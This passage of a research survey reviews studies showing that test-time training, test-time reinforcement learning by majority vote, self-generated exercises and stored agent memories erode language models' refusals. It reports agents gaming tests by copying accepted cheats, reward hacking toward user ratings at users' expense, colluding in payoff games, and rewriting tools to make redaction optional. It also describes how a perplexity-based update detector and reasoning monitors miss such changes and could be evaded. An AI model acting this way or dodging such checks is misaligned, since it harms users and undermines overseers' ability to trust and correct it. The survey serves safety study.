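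Another test suggests that some models became more compliant in general. Antonelli and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless requests on subjects similar to those of the harmful ones. Llama3 8B wrongly refused 30.0% of the time without updates and 10.2% after two steps, while its ASR@10 on the matching harmful requests rose from 0% to 24%. Qwen2.5 7B does not fit this explanation. After one step, it wrongly refused more often than before (6.8% instead of 2.4%), but its ASR@10 on the harmful requests still rose from 6% to 46%.

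The study also included two models adapted through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, because no company offered a dedicated service for test-time training. When Qwen3 8B and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B trained on the request alone, their ASR@10 was 0% after both five and ten steps. This provides limited reassurance about Qwen3 8B, because on the researchers' own machines its ASR@10 had reached only 2% at those lengths, but 16% after a single step.

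With hostile adaptation data, test-time training removed most refusals.

### Garbled answers that look harmful

A model that trains on one short text can overfit and write nonsense. It may repeat the request, loop over a few words, or open with an agreeable phrase and then say nothing useful. None of these answers helps an attacker, but a language model acting as judge may label the last kind harmful because of its agreeable opening.

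To measure this problem, Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge on 300 answers that people had already labeled, and it agreed with the human labels 91.0% of the time. They then added 50 garbled answers from their own experiments, all of which the judge labeled harmful, and its accuracy fell to 78.0%. They describe this as overestimating the attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points, but the 13 points are the judge's loss of accuracy on a test set they built. A different number of garbled answers would have changed that figure, so it does not measure how much the problem would have inflated the results in the main experiments.

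Their correction adds a second judge, which decides whether an answer has real content. An answer counts as harmful only if it has content and the safety judge labels it harmful. The second judge caught all 50 garbled answers, while simple rules that check for repetition and similar faults caught 45. At first it rejected some real answers that the benchmark had cut short. After Antonelli and colleagues instructed it to ignore the cuts, accuracy on the enlarged set rose to 92.3%.

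Antonelli and colleagues apply this correction to all their attack success rates, so a garbled answer counts as safe. A fall in ASR@10 after more steps could therefore mean that the model had gone back to refusing or that it had stopped making sense. They also used lower learning rates for most of the longer runs, which may explain some of the decline.

The safety judge still makes mistakes on ordinary answers, and ASR@10 magnifies them. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, and its errors were independent, a model that refused everything would still have an ASR@10 of about 5%. Small differences between low figures are therefore weak evidence, but errors at that rate can't explain the rise to 38% in Qwen2.5 7B.

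### Checking an update before the model answers

A reset after each answer keeps one user's prompt from affecting the next user, but it does not protect the answer to that prompt, because the system updates the weights, writes the answer and only then restores the source model. Every harmful answer that Antonelli and colleagues counted after an update came from a system that reset its weights on schedule. Testing only the source model of such a system gives little information about the weights that produce the answers.

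An operator therefore needs a safeguard that works before the answer goes out, such as an anchor on the update or a test of the updated weights. Antonelli and colleagues propose a test based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely options. If an update makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, the openings of such answers should have lower perplexity under the updated model.

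The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the opening of an answer that complies. For each pair, it subtracts the perplexity of the opening after the update from the perplexity before it. It then calculates

d = (average drop in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the drops)

and flags the update if d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. For example, if perplexity drops by 3 on average with a standard deviation of 4, d is 0.75. That would flag an update to Llama3 8B, whose threshold is 0.56, but not one to Qwen3 8B, whose threshold is 0.77. The provider doesn't need to see the training data, only the weights before and after.

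Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with five-step adapter updates. They set the thresholds on half of the cases and measured errors on the other half. The detector caught every update that used hostile data and wrongly flagged at most 2% of those that used everyday instructions or mathematics problems. These rates come from about 50 hostile and 50 harmless updates per model, so a detector that misses a few percent of attacks could have caught all of them in this test by chance. They also did not test the condition in which a model trains only on the request, so it is unclear whether the detector would detect the damage in the table above.

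The method depends on keeping the harmful set secret. Antonelli and colleagues say that an attacker could probably escape detection by guessing the set's contents, or by designing the update to avoid changing perplexity on similar text, though they did not test this.

Feng, Qu and colleagues later found that the detector could fail even when nobody was trying to evade it. They applied it to Qwen3 8B in their chat system, comparing the weights at the end of each conversation with those of the source model. At the published threshold, it flagged none of the 100 hostile conversations, 73 of which had succeeded. When they set a new threshold using half of the conversations, it still caught none in the other half.

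They also ran the check after every message, still with the published threshold. This flagged 80% of the hostile conversations but also 81% of 400 ordinary ones, so the check could not distinguish between them. Their explanation is that the updates mainly made the model more willing to fulfill the request in that conversation, so perplexity did not fall consistently across the private set, which covers many subjects.

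It worked better to screen the messages before the model trained on them. A separate safety model flagged all 100 hostile conversations before the final request, though Feng, Qu and colleagues do not report how often it would flag an ordinary conversation.

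## Language models that train on their own answers

Training on a prompt teaches a language model to predict the prompt's words, which may do little for the quality of its answer. To train on its own answers instead, a system needs a way to grade them, but users' questions come without correct answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which grades answers by majority vote.

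### How agreement becomes a reward

TTRL handles each question as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers, which vary by chance.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer, such as the number at the end of a calculation. The most common result becomes the pseudo-label.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its result matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The model takes a training step on 32 of the answers, which makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.

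The strength of the push on each answer depends on its advantage, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times, refusing six times and complying twice, and the program treats all the refusals as the same answer. Refusals are the majority, so each earns a reward of 1 and each complying answer earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each refusal an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or +0.58, and each complying answer an advantage of −0.75/0.43, or −1.73. The training step therefore makes the model more likely to refuse.

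Now suppose that six answers comply, all with the same result, and two refuse. The formula takes no account of what the answers say, so each complying answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each refusal gets −1.73. The same step therefore makes the model less likely to refuse.

If all eight answers agree, every reward equals the mean and the model doesn't change. The vote has the most effect where the model's answers are inconsistent, and it can turn one answer's small lead into a large one. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and otherwise complies with the same result every time, refusals will be the majority in about 93% of votes with 64 answers. Each time they are, training makes the model more likely to refuse in the next vote.

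### What voting does to accuracy

Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy but not alignment. They trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, then scored it on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%.

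The model trained on the AIME questions 80 times and kept its changes from one question to the next. So despite its name, the method is closer to continual learning than to training that is reset after each answer.

A majority vote can help even when it picks the wrong answer. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were scattered, and its most common answer made up just 16.6% of the total. If ten answers are all wrong and only two of them match, the vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other eight no reward.

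This protection disappears when many answers share a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards a popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote then grows from round to round. Its remedy is to check answers with outside tools. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can also amplify noise when no answer has a clear lead, and proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

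*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that methods in which a model rewards itself work at first but collapse as training continues, and that small training sets prevent the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to the fact that training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so a bias that starts on a few questions can spread to the rest.

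In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with their own version of the voting reward and tested it on competition questions. They ran the training three times with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Every run ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, after one, two or three updates. Their settings differed from those of Zuo and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that every version of TTRL is this fragile.

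The majority vote did not reveal the problem in the run that collapsed after two updates. Between the update that damaged the model and the one that ruined it, the majority answer's accuracy on the training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the model's answers agreed with each other more often. Over the same period, the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. High agreement can therefore mislead an operator, much as low entropy can in an image classifier.

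### Refusals when harmful prompts join the stream

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how TTRL affects alignment. They used five small models that had already been trained to follow instructions, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained for 250 steps on questions from AMC, another mathematics competition, with eight prompts per step and 64 votes per prompt.

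They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals. One set, Llama Artifacts, contains prompts tuned against Llama 3 8B. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

Training on mathematics alone barely changed the attack success rate (ASR). Across five models and three sets of prompts, the ASR moved by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on the WildJailbreak set, where the ASR fell from 35% to 5%.

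Khattar and colleagues then mixed harmful prompts into the training questions, six for every ten mathematics problems. They tested the models on other prompts from the same jailbreak set. The table gives the ASR before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
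| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

The ASR fell in 13 of the 15 pairs, stayed the same in one and rose by 12 points in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever response to the added prompts is already more common in a model, refusing or complying.

Most of the table fits this account, but two of the three pairs that test it best do not. In all three, the model fulfilled most of the harmful requests before training, so under this account, the ASR should have risen. It rose in one pair, fell by two points in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

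Small changes in the table are also hard to interpret. Before any training, Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR of 20% on WildJailbreak in the mathematics-only experiment and 6% in this one. On Llama Artifacts, it started at 0% and 18%. Because the model was the same, the differences must come from the choice of test prompts or from chance. A fall from 9% to 2% is therefore weak evidence, while a fall from 41% to 3% is much stronger.

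Training with the added prompts left the models 1.5 to 14 percentage points less accurate at mathematics than clean training did, even though Khattar and colleagues lengthened these runs to 350 steps so that the models would see as many mathematics problems as before. In eight of the 15 pairs, all eight with Llama models, accuracy ended lower than it had started. Clean training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 6.5% to 14.0%, but training with Llama Artifacts prompts mixed in lowered it to 0%.

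This may be because the models had begun to reuse stock phrases regardless of the problem, as seen in the training logs. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when the answer was not 0. This behavior also makes the safety results harder to interpret, because a model that answers harmful requests with stock phrases would get a low ASR even if it had not become better at recognizing harm.

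### Why refusals win votes so easily

Khattar and colleagues partly attribute the frequent drops in ASR to an artifact of how votes were counted. TTRL was designed for questions with short final answers, and their version counted the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so their votes accumulate, while votes for harmful answers are split because those answers end in many different ways.

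Refusals can therefore win the vote without being the majority. Suppose five of eight answers comply and end in five different words, while three refuse and end in the same word. Refusal wins with three votes. The mean reward is 0.375, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.29 and each complying answer has −0.77. The model becomes more likely to refuse even though it complied in most of its answers.

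This could explain why Qwen2.5 0.5B's ASR fell from 74% to zero, but not why the larger Qwen2.5 model's ASR rose from a similar starting point. In a preliminary test, Khattar and colleagues gave every answer without a number the same blank result. The ASR on one jailbreak set then fell further as they added more harmful prompts, but this didn't hold for every model and attack.

Much of the safety improvement from voting may depend on how a program parses the end of each answer, and an operator could change that program for unrelated reasons. If the program grouped answers by meaning instead, all the complying answers might count together and win the vote.

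Khattar and colleagues removed the effect in one case with a filter that gave no reward unless the winning result was a number, so refusals earned nothing. When they trained Qwen2.5 0.5B this way with harmful prompts in the mix, its ASR didn't fall and its mathematics accuracy didn't suffer. They also showed that an attacker can exploit TTRL to make a model much more harmful, and that this filter does not prevent it.

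### Ordinary instructions can weaken refusals

In another experiment, Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with 50 everyday instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Three models became clearly less safe. On JailbreakV-28k, the ASR rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 9% to 22% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 20% for Llama 3.2 3B. The other two models' ASR rose by only two or three points, which could be due to chance. All five models did worse at mathematics than after clean training.

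Khattar and colleagues' explanation is again that models normally comply with everyday instructions, so the training strengthens compliance, and this carries over to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with written answers.

The explanation is plausible, but the voting rule makes it less certain. Two good answers to an open-ended instruction rarely end in the same word, so a vote on the last token is a poor way to identify which answer followed the instruction best. The models may have become more compliant for another reason, such as general damage from a nearly random reward.

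This is probably the most worrying of the three experiments for an operator, because a public chat service receives far more everyday instructions than competition mathematics problems, and the operator would have little reason to filter them out.

### Models that write their own exercises

A model can also invent the questions it trains on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of several such systems before and after they trained themselves. The paper also covers agents that learn through stored memories, without changes to their weights.

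Absolute-Zero, the system they examined most closely, has one model play two roles. The proposer writes coding problems and earns a reward for ones that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from, and the solver tries to answer them. A computer runs the code to check each solution, so the solver's reward depends on whether its answer works, not on how many other answers agree with it.

Shao and colleagues tested four published Absolute-Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models those were trained from. They used three sets of harmful requests and measured the safe rate, which is the share of requests that did not get a harmful answer.

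| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% |

The safe rate fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The two Coder models changed far more on a fourth test, made up of 160 requests for malicious software. The smaller model refused 50 requests before training itself and one afterward. The larger one went from 52 refusals to eight.

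Meanwhile, all four models became better at mathematics. The 7B Base model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose from 64.8% to 74.4%.

To see when the damage happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and measured the safe rate on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate drifted gradually downward throughout the run. Comparing each version only with the previous one might therefore never reveal a change large enough to cause concern, so an operator also needs to compare each version with the source model.

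The two other systems also became less safe:

- **AgentGen** generates simulated environments and planning tasks, and trains an agent on them. It started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and its safe rate fell on a test of 2,000 agent tasks.
- **SEAgent** operates a computer through its screen and practices on tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 risky computer tasks, the share that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

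SEAgent's figure may partly reflect the agent's greater competence. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. But competence can't explain the whole change, because a separate measure of whether the agent intended to do something unsafe also got worse in most categories. After training itself, the agent carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

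### Looking for a cause and a repair

Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions that Absolute-Zero had generated and found only coding tasks, none of them explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original 7B Coder model to imitate the correct solutions. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning.

They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task causes the damage. The experiment partly supports this, since harmless data was enough to weaken refusals under both kinds of training. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally does less damage, because the two runs may have differed in how much they changed the weights. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that repeated training on a model's own harmless output can undo safety training, even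 when refusals get positive feedback.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the 7B Base model with extra safety training after it had trained itself. They used 1,000 pairs of answers and direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer in each pair to the other. The model's safe rate on HarmBench rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it had before training itself.

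HarmBench has 400 requests, so self-training reduced the number of safe answers by 18, and the repair raised it by 13. These numbers are so small that chance could account for some of the change. Shao and colleagues did not report whether the repair would last if the model resumed self-training.

Guo and colleagues restored refusals much more easily in a fine-tuned Llama model, where ten safety examples were enough after a short run. Their model had received thorough safety training, most of which seemed to remain after the fine-tuning. A base model has had little or none, which may be why the 7B model gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests even before it trained itself. A full reset would also lose the ten points gained on MATH-500.

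### Why the two studies disagree

Khattar and colleagues found that refusals were stable when models trained on mathematics, while Shao and colleagues found that refusals declined steadily when models trained on code. The most obvious difference between the studies is the starting models. The Absolute-Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested started with little safety training, and weak refusals might be easier to erode.

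Later evidence counts against this explanation. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from three instruction-tuned models that refused nearly every harmful request. They trained each one for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a method for mathematics that selects answers by majority vote and also encourages novel ones. With EVOL-RL, the share of 520 harmful requests that the models refused fell as follows:

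| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute-Zero had a similar effect. So neither strong refusals at the start nor training on mathematics guarantees stability. The type of reward doesn't seem to be decisive either, since refusals declined both when the reward came from a vote and when it came from running code. By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe.

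The amount of training is a more likely explanation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, or about 6,400 prompts at 32 per step. Khattar and colleagues' models processed 2,000 prompts in their whole run, drawn from only about 80 different problems. Khattar and colleagues also trained a LoRA add-on instead of the original weights, and Guo and colleagues had found that this protects refusals when the training data is limited.

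Light training can't fully explain this, though, because mixing in other prompts moved the ASR by as much as 74 points with the same add-on and learning rate. The updates were strong enough to change how the models responded to harmful requests, but training on mathematics alone mostly didn't have that effect.

The kind of task may matter because a competition problem has little in common with a harmful request, while writing a program is very close to writing a malicious one. This explanation would fit the Coder models' results, where refusals almost vanished for malicious software but the safe rate fell by at most 11 points on the general tests. It fits Liu and colleagues' results with EVOL-RL less well.

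The studies also measured safety differently. Khattar and colleagues used jailbreaks, and some of their models had almost no room to get worse, such as Llama 3 8B, which already fulfilled 90% of the Llama Artifacts requests. Shao and colleagues used mostly plain requests, which show more directly whether a model still refuses when nobody is trying to trick it. Liu and colleagues counted refusals, so an answer that neither refused nor gave useful help would have counted against the model.

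Small tests can also produce conflicting results. Xu and colleagues measured refusals after a milder kind of self-training, in which Qwen3-8B imitated its own most common answers to mathematics problems. In a test with ten harmful prompts, refusals appeared to fall by ten percentage points. When they repeated the test with 50 prompts, refusals fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points in three runs. They concluded only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points, so there could be no effect or a serious one.

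## Agents that learn from stored experience

Agents that keep written notes can learn during use without changing their weights. Several studies have found that these stored lessons weaken refusals, as self-training does, even though notes should be easier to control than self-trained weights.

### From a finished task to a later prompt

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a loop that many of these agents share:

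1. The agent attempts a task, which leaves a record of its actions, and receives feedback on how well it did.
2. The system condenses the record into a short lesson and adds it to a memory, M.
3. When a new task x arrives, the system selects the most relevant lessons, M(x).
4. The system adds these lessons to the prompt, and the model responds.

The response is

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the language model with weights θ, and the square brackets mean that the task and the lessons form one prompt. Only M changes from task to task. If the operator empties it, the agent goes back to behaving like the source model.

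The lessons can be bland. One agent in a simulated household stored the advice to break complex tasks into smaller steps and do them in order.

### A coding agent that refused less

Shao and colleagues also tested this kind of memory using SE-Agent, which distills strategies from its past attempts, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had spent three rounds fixing real software bugs, the researchers put its strategies into the prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malicious software that they had used on self-trained models.

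Refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and harmful successes rose from one (an ASR of 0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the other 40 cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the ASR understates the change in its willingness to comply.

The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, regaining a little over a quarter of what it had lost, and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%, reversing a little over a third of its earlier rise.

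### Learning from ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested memories that include users' reactions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by reassuring them and suggesting that they breathe deeply.

On average, the seven models followed the highly rated pattern at the expense of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. Without the memories, none of them did. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues what earned high ratings and neglects what the ratings were meant to measure. Telling the agents to treat memories as references lowered the rate to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to favor the wrong action, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary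 history would mislead an agent.

In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of requests. The researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60, when it rose abruptly. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The size of the jump is uncertain because each test had only ten queries. But a safety check at round 50 would not have revealed the coming rise, whereas the safety of the self-trained models in the same study declined gradually.

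*MemEvoBench* (2026) also points to feedback as a cause of worsening behavior. When agents started with misleading entries in memory, the average attack success rate (ASR) over three rounds was 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%, with no clear trend. When users also gave biased feedback, it rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt lowered the first-round ASR from 76.2% to 55.5% on question-answering tasks but did not help on multi-step tasks.

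An agent system can also improve itself by rearranging its steps. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that scores best on coding problems. The best-scoring workflow generated three answers and then chose among them. On the requests for malicious software, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The choosing step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which puts refusals at a disadvantage. If each of the three attempts refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a workflow could lose most of its refusals this way even if the model became no more willing to comply.

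### Lessons from harmless tasks only

Zhao and colleagues tested whether memory causes trouble when every stored lesson comes from a harmless task. They used seven models and two memory systems: Agent Workflow Memory, which builds its store in advance and then freezes it, and ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons during use. In the frozen-memory tests, web agents learned from 812 website tasks and household agents from 269 simulated chores. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

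The table shows the ASR without memory and with the frozen memory. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the web portion of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases, and SafeAgentBench has 269 dangerous household instructions.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
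| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The ASR rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why it rose every time.

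With ReasoningBank, the attack success rate (ASR) rose early and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, Qwen3 32B's ASR on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more failures among 657 cases. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

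Three annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the lessons had encouraged the agent to act. For example, when asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent retrieved advice about finding and activating "key components" and planned both steps. In other cases, the lessons had only helped the agent produce a correctly formatted plan. These made up at most 17% of the examined cases on BrowserART but 18% to 39% on SafeAgentBench, depending on the model. Part of the rise in household ASR therefore reflects greater competence rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

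Zhao and colleagues also tried storing refusals. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the stream of tasks and controlled which kind of experience entered the memory. When the memory held only successful completions of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate kept rising. Storing refusals, alone or alongside completions, largely prevented the rise. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse some of them.

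### Assistants that rewrite their own instructions and tools

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lifelike setting. The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including email, calendars, and medical and financial records. It first completes five tasks and gets feedback on whether it did them properly. During this stage it may rewrite one part of itself (its standing instructions, memory or tools). The researchers then freeze the agent and give it five more tasks in which a newly learned habit could do harm, for instance by revealing private details to the wrong person. A paired agent that never updated itself takes the same tests.

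Across three models and 720 tests, the updated agents failed 316 times (43.9%) and the paired agents never failed. The updated agents also completed more tasks (47.2%) than the paired agents (35.7%).

The zero is largely a result of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times to find versions in which the updated agent failed and the paired agent stayed safe. Across all versions tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32.2%) and the paired agents 833 times (24.3%). This comparison is fairer, though it still favors the paired agents because the search targeted failures by the updated ones. The experiment is good evidence that such failures can happen without an attacker, but it is not good evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

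The pressure on the agents is fairly realistic because users ask only for things like efficiency and completeness. But the feedback is never about safety, whereas a real user might complain about a leaked medical record.

Agents that rewrote their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for those that rewrote their instructions and 37.1% for those that rewrote their memory. In one tool, removing sensitive details became optional instead of the default. Such faults are hard to catch by reading the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools.

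### Games that reward a change of behavior

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that self-improving agents can reach a point where experience overrides their training. The agents in their experiments keep a history of decisions and rewards in the prompt. "Alignment" here means following a trained preference, such as using a tool on hard mathematics problems or declining to collude in a game. The experiments did not measure whether agents refuse harmful requests.

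In the mathematics experiment, agents lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one. Agents first worked on easy problems, where skipping the tool was usually sensible, and then on hard ones.

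After five rounds, Qwen3-4B's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, and its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.3%. Han and colleagues had also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model to use the tool. That version's tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%, so it ended up below the version without this training on both measures.

In the game, each of eight agents decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The other agents' capital did not change. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% of agents trained against collusion by one method and 35.7% of those trained by another. Collusion then spread over the next rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures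 reduced collusion, often to nearly zero.

These agents were mostly responding to the payoffs the researchers set. Colluding raises an agent's average payoff whenever the chance of success is above one half, and the shared history helped each agent estimate that chance. In another experiment, however, a six-round bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their assigned roles rarely broke them, while untrained agents did so more often as the game went on. The experiments show that a short history can outweigh a trained preference when the rewards favor it, but they don't measure how often such rewards occur in real work.

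### Cheating that spreads through shared records

A stored record can also carry behavior from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Their instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. The paper counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

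When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. By contrast, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it if it stayed in the record. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates were less effective if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

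Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw, so it is still unknown how often cheating would start to spread this way in real software teams.

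### Lasting learning or a longer prompt?

The weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the agents might simply have been reacting to a long prompt full of talk about getting tasks done. Vaid found that a single sentence can have a large effect. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, though they had no earlier work to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

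Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by replacing the lessons with padding of the same length, mostly restatements of the existing instructions. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without lessons, 51% with them and 38% with the padding. Across five models and two benchmarks, padding changed the rate by at most 3.3 percentage points in either direction, while lessons raised it by 2.6 to 16 points.

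Length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. But the household prompts also included an instruction to discuss whether to use each lesson before planning, which the padding lacked. A better control would use the same format for generic advice that no agent had learned. If the ASR rose just as much, the cause would be encouragement to act, with little contribution from the agent's own experience.

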